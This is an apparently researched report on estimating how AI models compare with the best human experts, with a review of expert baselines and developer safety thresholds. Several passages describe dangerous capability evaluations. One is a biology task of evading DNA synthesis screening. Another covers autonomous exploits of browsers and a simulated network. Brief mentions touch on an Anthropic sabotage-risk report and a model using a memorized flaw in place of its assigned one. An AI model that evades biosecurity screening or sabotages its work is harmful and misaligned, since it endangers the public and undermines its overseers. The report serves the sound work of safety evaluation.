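Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the interval with a bootstrap that resampled the tasks and the AI runs within each task. According to their appendix, they kept the expert results fixed. The interval therefore shows how much the answer might change with other tasks or AI runs, but not with other experts. This omission is serious because they also report a large variance in human performance.

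The best of three randomly chosen experts is at the 75th percentile on average, but in any one sample could easily be at the 40th or the 98th. Averaging over eight tasks reduces this variation, but the average percentile would still vary between about 62 and 88 if Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the recruitment many times.

How much a better group of experts would reduce the multiplier depends on how much experts vary, which the paper doesn't quantify. The table shows the results for four possible amounts of variation. It assumes that the logarithm of an expert's compute efficiency follows a bell curve, that the baseline equals the average for the best of three experts, and that 10,000 people are eligible.

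| An expert one standard deviation above average is more efficient by a factor of | Best of 10,000, relative to the best of three | People ahead of Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2 times | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 times | 19 |
| 2 | 8 times | 200 |
| 3 | 27 times | 540 |

A multiplier of 2.3 could therefore mean that nobody is better than Opus 5.5 or that several hundred people are. These estimates would be higher if the distribution had a heavier tail than the bell curve.

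If the recent trend in efficiency continues, even a large error in estimating how good the best humans are would shift the date when AI matches them by months rather than years. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. In the third row of the table, a model would have to be 3.5 times as efficient as Opus 5.5 to match the best of 10,000, which would take between five and six months at that rate. In the last row, it would take about eleven months. Final scores have improved more slowly, with a doubling time of 14.6 months, so the same kind of error would shift the date further on that measure.

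### ABC-Bench: molecular biology with code

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with biologists on three tasks: designing DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, programming a laboratory robot to assemble DNA, and disguising a sequence so that DNA suppliers' screening systems do not recognise it. The third task makes the test relevant to biosecurity.

The experts had a PhD in a field such as molecular or computational biology, or equivalent industry experience. They needed at least a year of practical molecular biology and two years of programming in Python. They earned $200 for each task they finished, had up to five hours for each, and could not use AI. Each model attempted each task ten times. The table compares the experts with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the strongest model that did not refuse a substantial share of the work.

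| Task | Experts | Experts' mean score (± standard error) | Gemini's mean score | Gemini's percentile among the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment design | 12 | 0.33 ± 0.12 | 0.94 | 92nd |
| Screening evasion | 13 | 0.22 ± 0.07 | 0.78 | 100th |
| Robot programming | 9 | 0.20 ± 0.09 | 1.00 | 100th |

Liu and colleagues report that every model outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. For fragment design, this says very little, because the median expert scored about zero. The paper does not list individual scores, but its other figures reveal them:

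- Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score of 1.00 on the samples it did not refuse, yet it was only at the 92nd percentile. One of the 12 experts must therefore have had a perfect score too.
- A model with 0.76 was also at the 92nd percentile, while Kimi K2.5, with 0.75, was at the 58th. Four experts must have scored about 0.75.
- These five experts account for a total of about 4.0. The mean of 0.33 implies a total of 4.0 for all 12, so the other seven scored zero or very close to it.

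This pattern also reproduces the published standard error of 0.12. Any model that got part of the task right would have beaten the median expert.

The zeros may reflect the test more than the biologists' ability. Liu and colleagues point out that an expert would normally design fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand instead of writing a Python script, and they found coding errors in several submissions. A biologist who designs DNA well but programs badly could easily have scored zero. Liu and colleagues also suspect that early feedback would have raised the scores.

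In fragment design, one expert reached the maximum score, so no model could have beaten the whole group. Gemini did beat all 13 experts at screening evasion and all nine at robot programming, which supports the first claim for those two tasks. But by the rank-based bound from earlier, up to 21 percent of eligible biologists could still be better than Gemini at screening evasion, and up to 28 percent at robot programming. In a profession of 10,000, those limits are about 2,100 and 2,800 people.

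Results from newer models have added little to this comparison. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind ABC-Bench, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The model did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.4, on all three tasks but set no records. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without learned refusals set a record for screening evasion, while the safeguarded version refused the task. No model can set a new record in robot programming because two models in the original study already had perfect scores.

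SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports more mixed results on work that requires biological creativity. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, outscored only about half of the experts at screening evasion. Anyone claiming that an AI system exceeds experts "at molecular biology" would have to specify which of these tasks they mean.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

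The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about problems in laboratory work with viruses, and many include an image. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed them, and the developers removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist only questions in their claimed areas of expertise. The virologists averaged 22.1 percent. SecureBio then compared each model with each virologist on the questions that virologist had answered, and reported the share of virologists the model outperformed.

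| Model | Score | Virologists outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | 100% |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | Not reported |

GPT-5.5 was the second model to outperform every virologist tested, after Gemini 3.1 Pro. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score as 52.0 percent, plus or minus 0.3 points, a margin that reflects repeated runs on the same questions. With 322 questions, the choice of questions alone would give a standard error of almost 3 points.

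xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports the highest score, but it may not be comparable with the others. The card does not say whether the model had to identify every correct answer or only choose one. OpenAI's o3 scored about 15 points higher when it only had to choose one, and that difference is slightly larger than Grok's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also does not compare Grok with virologists on matched questions, so it does not show how many of them Grok would beat.

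The percentiles of 75, 81 and 94 are consistent with the three models outperforming 27, 29 and 34 of 36 virologists. If a model beats all 36, the rank-based upper bound on the share of virologists who are better than it is 8 percent, or 800 people in a profession of 10,000. This is the strongest result from recruited experts, and it supports the first claim and a modest version of the second, that the model is above roughly the 92nd percentile. Even that assumes the virologists are a representative sample, but SecureBio recruited many participants at a conference and by email.

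Luck affects the top human score more than usual here, because each virologist answered only some of the questions. If all 36 had a 22 percent chance of answering any question correctly, and each answered 20, the top score would still average about 43 percent. In another SecureBio test, of rare biological knowledge, GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert except one, who had answered only two questions in their own field.

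The answer key also limits what the test can show. Each correct answer is a consensus among a few virologists, and SecureBio noticed some questions on which AI models consistently gave a different answer. If the best virologist also disagreed with the consensus and was right, their answer would be marked wrong.

### The projection to "+6 SD"

A forum commenter used these percentiles to predict when a model would be as good as a virologist six standard deviations above the mean. The commenter converted each percentile into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so GPT-4 Turbo's 43rd percentile became −0.18 and o3's 94th became +1.55. A line through six such points rose by about 0.9 standard deviations a year and would reach +6 around 2030.

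The conversion is reasonable near the middle of the group, where some virologists scored above the model and others below it, but no data support it at +6 SD. On a bell curve, only about one person in a billion is that far above the mean, and there are far fewer than a billion virologists. On a Laplace distribution, the thicker-tailed alternative used earlier, about one person in 9,700 is. So +6 SD could be a level no one has ever reached, or the level of the best person in a profession of about 10,000 people, and a sample of 36 virologists is too small to tell which.

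The projection also exceeds the test's maximum score of 100 percent. The score and percentile of o3 imply a standard deviation of about 14 points among the virologists, so a score six standard deviations above their mean of 22.1 percent would be about 106 percent.

Later results can't confirm the trend either, because once a model outperforms everyone, its percentile is 100 and its position on the bell curve is infinite. A model at +2 standard deviations would beat all 36 virologists 44 percent of the time, and one at +3 would do so 95 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 beat all 36, which fits the commenter's line, where a model from April 2026 is at about +2.4, but would also fit many other lines.

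### The FrontierMath contest

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, held a contest at MIT in 2025 to find a human baseline for FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. About 40 people took part, roughly half outstanding undergraduates and half subject experts. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet but not generative AI, and the top three teams won prizes of $400 to $1,000.

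The teams solved 13 to 26 percent of the problems, averaging 19 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini solved five of the 23 problems, or 22 percent. It beat the average team but solved one problem fewer than the best team, so the result does not support even the first claim. If the problems are a random sample of similar ones, the 95 percent interval for o4-mini's success rate runs from about 7 to 44 percent.

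The contest is most useful for showing how much the human baseline depends on its definition. If a problem counts as solved when any of the eight teams solved it, the humans score 35 percent. Epoch AI considers this too generous, because the humans have eight attempts and the model has one. But the average team score is too harsh, since no team had an expert in every advanced subject. Adjusting for the easier mix of problems in the full collection raised the average to about 30 percent and the any-team score to about 52 percent. Epoch AI doubts this method, because it would have given o4-mini 37 percent on the full collection, where the model scored 19 percent.

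AI systems have since far exceeded these figures. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, scores 98 percent on Tier 4, a set of problems harder than any in the contest. A team like those at MIT almost certainly could not match that score in an afternoon, and probably no individual mathematician could either, because the problems come from so many fields.

That is still a claim about one person taking the whole test in limited time. Each problem can be solved by at least one human, its author, and Epoch AI had to drop one problem from the contest because its author was competing. The contest does not measure how the leading specialist on each problem would do with a few weeks to work on it, and at a score of 98 percent the test has almost no room left to measure a model's lead over such specialists.

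### Placing "top performers" on a common scale

In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to compare models with top humans across many tests. It started from an existing method that places AI models and benchmarks on one scale, so that a model's position can be estimated from whichever tests it has taken. The method assumes that a single underlying ability explains all the scores. The lab added groups of humans to the scale as if they were models, using their scores from published studies.

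On this scale, average humans are at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54, domain experts at 2.54, committees of experts at 2.97 and "top performers" at 4.53. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, was at 2.81. The lab extended the trend of the leading models in a straight line and forecast that AI would reach the top performers in October 2027, with a 95 percent interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

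The lab acknowledges that most of the human groups are based on two to four data points. The top-performer group has two, both scores of 90 percent. One is the best player's score on GeoBench, which tests the ability to work out where a photograph was taken. The other is the score of a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist on MATH, a collection of school competition problems. The group has no reference population, and therefore no population size N, so the 4.53 cannot represent the best member of any defined profession.

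Its exact position is also doubtful. The medallist answered MATH problems of all levels, but the lab entered the score under level 5, the hardest, which makes the medallist look more able than the evidence shows. Scores near the maximum are also a poor guide to ability. If scores rise with ability along a logistic curve, going from 90 to 95 percent takes as much extra ability as going from 50 to 68. A few lucky or careless answers could change the top performers' estimated positions a lot, and the lab gives no uncertainty interval for them.

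In mathematics, AI has advanced faster than forecast. The lab named FrontierMath as one of the two hardest benchmarks and as a sign that elite individual performance was still out of reach. GPT-6 Astra reached its Tier 4 result at least a year before the forecast date, and several models had already achieved perfect scores on the 2026 Olympiad problems. There is no comparable evidence here for identifying photographs, the other half of the top performers' position.

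One likely reason for the error is the use of a straight-line fit. In TasteVal, the doubling time of the compute multiplier fell from 14 months to three at the end of 2025, so a line fitted to the earlier data would have greatly underestimated later growth. An interval around a straight line does not account for such a change, or for an error in estimating how well the best humans perform.

### Could any of these studies have fitted a tail?

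None of these studies did, and none tested enough people. The next table shows how many people or teams each study compared on the same task, and how many of their scores would be in the top fifth, the range used in the tail fit for the 200 experts. The third column gives the rank-based bound for an AI system that beats everyone in the study.

| Study | People or teams per comparison | Share who could still be ahead | Scores in the top fifth |
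|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | 3 on average | 63% | Fewer than 1 |
| FrontierMath contest | 8 teams | 31% | 1 or 2 |
| ABC-Bench, robot programming | 9 | 28% | About 2 |
| ABC-Bench, screening evasion | 13 | 21% | 2 or 3 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | About 36 | 8% | About 7 |

All of these are far below the minimum of about 20 exceedances that Belzile and Davison suggest. The fragment design scores would be unsuitable even with more people, because nearly all of them were at zero, three quarters or the maximum.

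Jaffe and Sherburn could still use the existing data for a simpler estimate. They could measure how much the experts on each task differed and pool the results over all eight tasks, which would give the standard deviation to within about 18 percent. Readers would then know roughly which row of the earlier table applies. The estimate would reflect luck as well as ability, because each expert made only one attempt, and it would still require an assumption about the shape of the tail.

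SecureBio could use the answers to individual questions on the virology test to separate ability from luck. A statistical model would estimate each virologist's ability and each question's difficulty, so that someone who answered two easy questions would not rank above someone who answered 30 hard ones. This would better estimate how much virologists differ, though 36 people would still be too few to determine ξ.

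A tail fit at the 90th percentile needs about 200 experts for each task. Recruiting that many is hardly affordable for projects like those in TasteVal, but it is more practical for a question-and-answer test, which takes each person only a few hours. In mammography, researchers with access to the individual scores of the 1,258 British readers mentioned earlier could estimate how well the best reader performs without recruiting anyone. The top tenth is about 126 readers, enough to estimate ξ with a standard error of about 0.07 if ξ is near −0.2.

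## Which safety thresholds depend on a comparison with top experts?

Only a few of the safety thresholds that AI developers have published depend on how a model compares with leading experts. The thresholds follow three designs, and some combine them:

- Comparison thresholds depend on whether a model can match or replace certain people, such as a company's researchers.
- Uplift thresholds depend on how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model than without it.
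- Outcome thresholds depend on whether the model achieves a stated result, such as breaking into a well-protected computer system, however well people would do.

Evaluators need to estimate the upper tail of human ability for some comparison thresholds, but not for thresholds of the other two designs.

### The current wording

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025 and has two levels. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework, but it still applied the 2025 thresholds to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The table also includes two thresholds from the September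 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Developer and threshold | What the model can do | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Uplift |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Let a well-resourced team do without one of a small number of world-leading specialists | Comparison and uplift |
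| Anthropic, AI research | Replace all the company's researchers at up to five times the cost, or double the rate of AI progress | Comparison or outcome |
| OpenAI, High biological | Give novices meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 | Uplift |
| OpenAI, Critical biological | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce a threat with no human involvement | Uplift or outcome |
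| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Outcome |
| OpenAI, High self-improvement | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Comparison and uplift |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | Work as a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or deliver a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Comparison or outcome |
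| Google DeepMind, weapons | Help actors with low or medium resources enough to add severely to the expected harm | Uplift |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | Comparison |

Only OpenAI's "superhuman" condition seems to require a model to be better than the best person now alive, which is the third of the five claims at the start. The framework does not define "superhuman", so it could also mean better than the best researcher at OpenAI, or better than nearly all researchers.

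Developers sometimes switch from one threshold design to another. In its list of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes a weapons threshold from March 2025 that covered models that could substantially uplift the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The current threshold for novel weapons refers to specialists instead.

### Matching one of a few hundred specialists

Anthropic defines its threshold for novel weapons using a hypothetical team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. A model meets the threshold if it could help this team develop and deploy a weapon whose consequences might be as bad as COVID-19 or worse, and if the team would have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists to do so with only the best AI models of 2023. A footnote explains "a small number" as "e.g., hundreds".

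This standard is much lower than "better than the best expert". If any of 300 specialists would do, the team could recruit the least able of them, so the model only has to replace that person. In a profession of 10,000, the 300th best member is at the 97th percentile. If a model outscored 99 randomly chosen members, an evaluator could be 95 percent confident that it was above that level. Showing with equal confidence that it beats the best member would require testing 9,500 members by the same method. The required sample also depends on what "hundreds" means. It would be 149 for 200 specialists and 32 for 900.

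The tail fit from the earlier example is also far more reliable at this level. The estimated score of the 300th best member is about 83 whether the shape parameter ξ is −0.2, −0.1 or 0, while the estimate for the best member ranged from 101 to 121. About six of the 200 people tested would belong to the top 300, so the evaluator has scores in that range and hardly needs to extrapolate.

Finding the right people to test is harder than doing the statistics. Few people have relevant experience of weapons development, and most of them are unlikely to volunteer, so an evaluator would probably test virologists or molecular biologists, whose skills only partly overlap with the relevant ones. The threshold also covers a whole project, from design to deployment, and a model could outscore 97 percent of biologists on exam questions without being able to replace a specialist on one. But a model that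 is worse than the specialists at most things might still be enough if it supplies the one piece of knowledge the team lacks.

### Replacing a research staff

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is based on the work of all its research scientists and research engineers together. If these employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for up to $5 billion a year would meet the threshold. Google DeepMind's version is based on the work of single teams and allows a smaller increase in cost.

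A model could replace a company's research staff without beating the best researcher, because many copies of a model with the ability of a typical researcher might together get as much done. Beating the best researcher on a test isn't enough to replace the staff. A model might plan experiments better than anyone at the company but be unable to work out why a large training run has failed, and the company would still need the people who can.

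Even a comparison with junior staff has proved difficult. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed an earlier version of the policy's threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work.

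The other way to meet the AI research threshold is to accelerate AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research explains much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold improvement. Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because progress also depends on other things, such as the supply of computing power.

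### Uplift without beating the experts

A model can greatly help novices even if it is much less able than leading experts. Suppose all five steps of a laboratory procedure must succeed. Novices working alone get each step right half the time, so they complete the procedure in 3 percent of attempts. A model with the skill of a decent graduate student raises their success rate to 80 percent per step and 33 percent overall. A leading specialist gets each step right 95 percent of the time and completes 77 percent of attempts. With the model's help, novices succeed about ten times as often as they did alone, but less than half as often as the specialist.

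The number of users also matters, because a model can advise thousands of people at a time and a leading specialist only a few.

A model can also outperform experts and still help novices little. Suppose four of the five steps are planning, each of which novices already get right 90 percent of the time using published information. The fifth is a manual technique at which they succeed only 2 percent of the time, so their overall success rate is 1.3 percent. A model that plans perfectly, better than any expert, but can't teach the technique raises that rate only to 2 percent. Users may also fail to benefit because they don't know what to ask or can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

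Measuring uplift does not require extreme value statistics, because it does not depend on the best novice's score. An evaluator randomly assigns novices to work with or without the model and compares the two groups' success rates. With about 30 people in each group, the evaluator would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 3 to 33 percent.

The answer still depends on the baseline chosen for the group without the model. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's baseline for its novel weapons threshold is the AI models available in 2023. Fixing the year prevents gradual progress from going unnoticed. If each new model adds 5 percentage points to the novices' success rate, comparing it with its predecessor always gives an uplift of 5 points, even after six generations have added 30.

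### Expert scores as a stand-in for uplift

Trials with novices are slow and expensive, so developers often use expert scores to judge uplift indirectly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four laboratory troubleshooting tests that the company uses for the High biological threshold. For three of them, the pass mark is about the 80th percentile of the tested experts' scores. For the fourth, it is the score the experts would get if their most common answer to each question counted as their joint answer.

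| Test | Experts behind the pass mark | Pass mark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Not stated | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers because a model might be able to answer a question it refuses. With this adjustment, GPT-6 Astra scores above three of the four pass marks instead of two. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as High.

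The pass marks are imprecise. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score. In a random sample of 12, the third-best expert could plausibly be anywhere from the 52nd to the 94th percentile of the profession. The pass marks would be even less certain if OpenAI used the best expert's score.

The larger problem is that these scores don't measure what a novice can do with the model's help. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies of uplift may change its conclusion. Until those studies are done, OpenAI has good reason to be cautious about a model that answers troubleshooting questions better than most experts, but that result does not show that a novice could follow the model's advice.

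### The Critical cybersecurity decision

OpenAI's 2026 decision about GPT-6 Astra shows how a developer can apply an outcome threshold. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, neither of which refers to human performance. The first is that it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many hardened critical systems in real use, and write working attacks that exploit them. The second is that it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

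On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. As a precaution, it paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra in which the model could use tools. According to OpenAI, monitoring of this kind added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

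On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra, after judging the new safeguards sufficient. The framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but didn't say what those safeguards should be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised the 2025 version for this gap. OpenAI therefore had to specify the safeguards during the same few weeks it was deciding whether the model needed them.

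The main evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in. Experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours the model had an attack that worked on a version without some of the usual protections. Adapting it to the official release took another 12 hours. The model also found a way, within 12 hours, to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

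The standard benchmarks were less informative. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but its training data may have included some of them. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used another it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff. During that test, the model also found two zero-days that were not part of it.

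An outcome threshold still requires someone to judge what counts as "many" systems and as "hardened". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside test on real software and hardware. The model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none of the hardest group, called Elite. OpenAI's system card adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But there were only seven Elite challenges, and by the same formula as for a clean sweep of experts, a model that fails all seven could still solve up to 35 percent of challenges like them.

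In December the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which gives evidence on complete attacks against a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network, called Zero Energy, in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Thesis9 also notes that no security team opposed the model, that the model's safeguards were off, and that a setup error gave it a head start.

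Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78 percent on this network, with 95 percent confidence. They provide much less information about other networks, because all the runs had the same target. Evaluators would have to test many different targets to support a claim about "many" systems, just as they would have to test many different experts to support a claim about a profession.

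An outcome threshold for hacking doesn't require an estimate of how good the best human hackers are. A few human teams can probably break into hardened browsers, but that doesn't make a model that does so without help any less dangerous. Outcome thresholds are also practical in cybersecurity because a computer can check whether an attack worked. The equivalent test for biological weapons would be to make one, so developers have to rely on substitutes such as troubleshooting questions.

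### The dispute over the self-improvement threshold

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement covers models that can fully automate AI research. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is that models advance by a generation, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time an equivalent advance took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

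*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the lagging indicator comes too late. If "several months" means six, AI would make as much progress before the condition was met as it would in 30 months at the 2024 rate. The post puts the figure at about three years and notes that Anthropic's threshold is a twofold acceleration. Anthropic's condition could also apply sooner because the company only has to expect the doubling.

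The leading indicator may not come much earlier. A company could automate most of its research with many copies of a model that is only as good as its average researcher. Earlier models might have been doing most of the company's research for a while before one was better than every human researcher.

OpenAI's framework has an earlier warning level for self-improvement, called High, but the only safeguard it requires is stronger security. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is still below that level, partly because it solved only 78 percent of a set of problems based on real bugs that had taken the company's researchers hours or days to fix.

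The post also objects that nobody can measure the threshold, because OpenAI has not defined a generation of progress or explained how to compare one release with another. On TasteVal, the test of experiment planning from the previous section, progress measured by the compute multiplier became nearly five times as fast at the end of 2025, but final scores have improved much more slowly. Whether progress is five times as fast as before could therefore depend on which measure OpenAI chooses.

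The third objection is that OpenAI judges itself. In its report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only one of the three risk categories with no outside evaluator. The system card for GPT-6 Astra lists outside tests by SecureBio for biology and Irregular for cybersecurity, but self-improvement again had no outside evaluator, only five tests by OpenAI.

The post's alternative is to halt when a model's METR time horizon passes two months. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This threshold still compares the model with people, but it uses the typical time that qualified people need instead of the performance of the best, so a small sample can give a usable estimate. Even a small sample would be expensive, because two months is about 330 working hours, and at the $119 an hour that TasteVal's experts cost, a single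 human attempt would cost about $40,000.

Experts are worth keeping as the reference. Thresholds for weapons exist largely because few people have the necessary skills, and Anthropic calls scarce human expertise "the primary barrier" to novel weapons. If that is right, comparing a model with those experts is the most direct way to test whether that barrier remains. An evaluator can also make the comparison before release, while a doubling in the rate of progress can be observed only after it has begun.

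Test results can also be hard to interpret without expert scores. For the Critical biological threshold, OpenAI uses four tests in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. In one, it predicts how small changes affect the function of a human protein. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the pass mark is 0.60. OpenAI says that it found the mark difficult to set and relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. The system card gives no human scores for this task, so readers can't tell whether 0.40 is below what a graduate student would score or above what any specialist could.

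OpenAI may soon depend on human comparisons even more. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's proposal for limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The proposal leaves the exact thresholds open. To set them, developers would need to know how good people are and how far a model exceeds them. The second is hard to measure once the model gets nearly every question right.

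These arguments support comparing models with experts, but not necessarily with the best one. An evaluator can estimate the level of a typical researcher, or of the 300th best in a profession of 10,000, much more accurately than that of the very best, and a model will reach either of those levels sooner. Anthropic similarly says of its AI research threshold that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

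## How should an evaluator state the claim and its error bars?

The evaluator who tested 200 experts has good reasons to distrust the best estimate, that nobody in the profession of 10,000 would beat the AI system's score of 105. The evaluator still has to report something definite, and can do so by making the strongest claim the data support, combining the errors that a model can handle, and presenting the remaining errors as scenarios.

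### The least evidence for each claim

| Claim: the AI system scores above | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The mean expert | A random sample of a few dozen experts, and an interval for the AI's lead that allows for the choice of experts and tasks and stays above zero |
| Everyone tested | An average over several AI runs that beats the sample maximum by more than the AI's margin of error |
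| The 95th percentile | Wins over all of 59 randomly chosen experts, or over all but one of 93 |
| The best of N people | Scores from about 200 or more random experts, and fewer than 0.05 people expected above the AI under every plausible tail |
| Any recorded human result | The record itself, set under comparable conditions, and a count of all the problems the AI tried |

The figure of 0.05 comes from the Poisson formula used earlier. If the expected number of people above the AI is 0.05, the chance that nobody is above it is 95 percent.

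Medical statisticians have a standard method for the claim about the mean. *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) describes multi-reader multi-case analysis, which generalises from the doctors and patients in a study to the populations they represent. It estimates the average reader's performance, so an evaluator can't use it for the other claims.

None of this evidence would show that an AI system exceeds anything a human could ever do. That claim requires an estimate of the endpoint, the ceiling on human performance, and Leonelli reports one sensibly. For each weightlifting event, he gives the probability that a ceiling exists, the probability that it lies within 10, 25 or 50 percent of the heaviest lifts, and the median estimate of the ceiling. A single interval would hide the possibility that there is no ceiling.

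### Which errors can go into an interval?

| Source of error | How to include it |
|---|---|
| AI runs | Resample the runs within each task |
| Tasks | Resample the tasks, using the same ones for the AI and the experts |
| Experts sampled | Resample the experts, with a fitted curve for the top scores |
| Luck within experts | Test at least some experts more than once |
| Tail shape | Average over values of ξ, with a stated prior |
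| Population size | Scenarios |
| Recruitment | Scenarios |

Leaving out one source of uncertainty can change the conclusion. *Chapter 10 Standalone CAD*, from an online book on reader studies, compares nine radiologists with software that looks for breast cancer. With false alarms on 20 percent of healthy cases, the radiologists correctly located 71 percent of the cancers on average and the software 59 percent. An analysis that allowed only for the choice of radiologists gave an interval of 8 to 16 points for the difference. Allowing for the choice of cases as well nearly tripled the interval's width, to between 0.4 and 23 points, and raised the p-value from 0.00015 to 0.04.

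Whether the error bars should include uncertainty from the choice of tasks depends on what the claim covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends explicit statistical models for AI evaluations. *New Report*, a summary of that work by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. A claim about "virology" or "programming" is about the wider population, so its interval has to include uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

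An evaluator can use the same summary to decide whether to collect more runs or more questions. The tested models averaged roughly 83 percent on each of two reasoning tasks. Their results on any one question were more consistent for word problems about tables than for problems about logical validity, but varied more from question to question. The evaluator would therefore gain most by adding runs for the logic problems and questions for the table problems.

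The AI and the experts should face the same tasks, because an unusually hard set then lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference between them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering tasks written by experts, ranks models this way. It uses 100 tasks with five runs each and resamples the tasks 2,000 times to get an interval for the average per-task difference between two models. An evaluator can use the same method to compare a model with an expert.

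### Resampling everything at once

TasteVal's interval resampled tasks and AI runs but kept the experts fixed. An evaluator with 200 experts can include all three by repeating the following steps a few thousand times:

1. Draw a new set of tasks, with repeats allowed, and rescore everyone on it.
2. Draw new AI runs within each task and average them.
3. Draw a new sample of 200 experts. Take scores below the threshold from the observed ones and scores above it from the fitted GPD.
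4. Choose the threshold again, refit the tail and calculate how many of the N people would score above the AI.

The results give a range for the number of people ahead, and an average chance that there are none.

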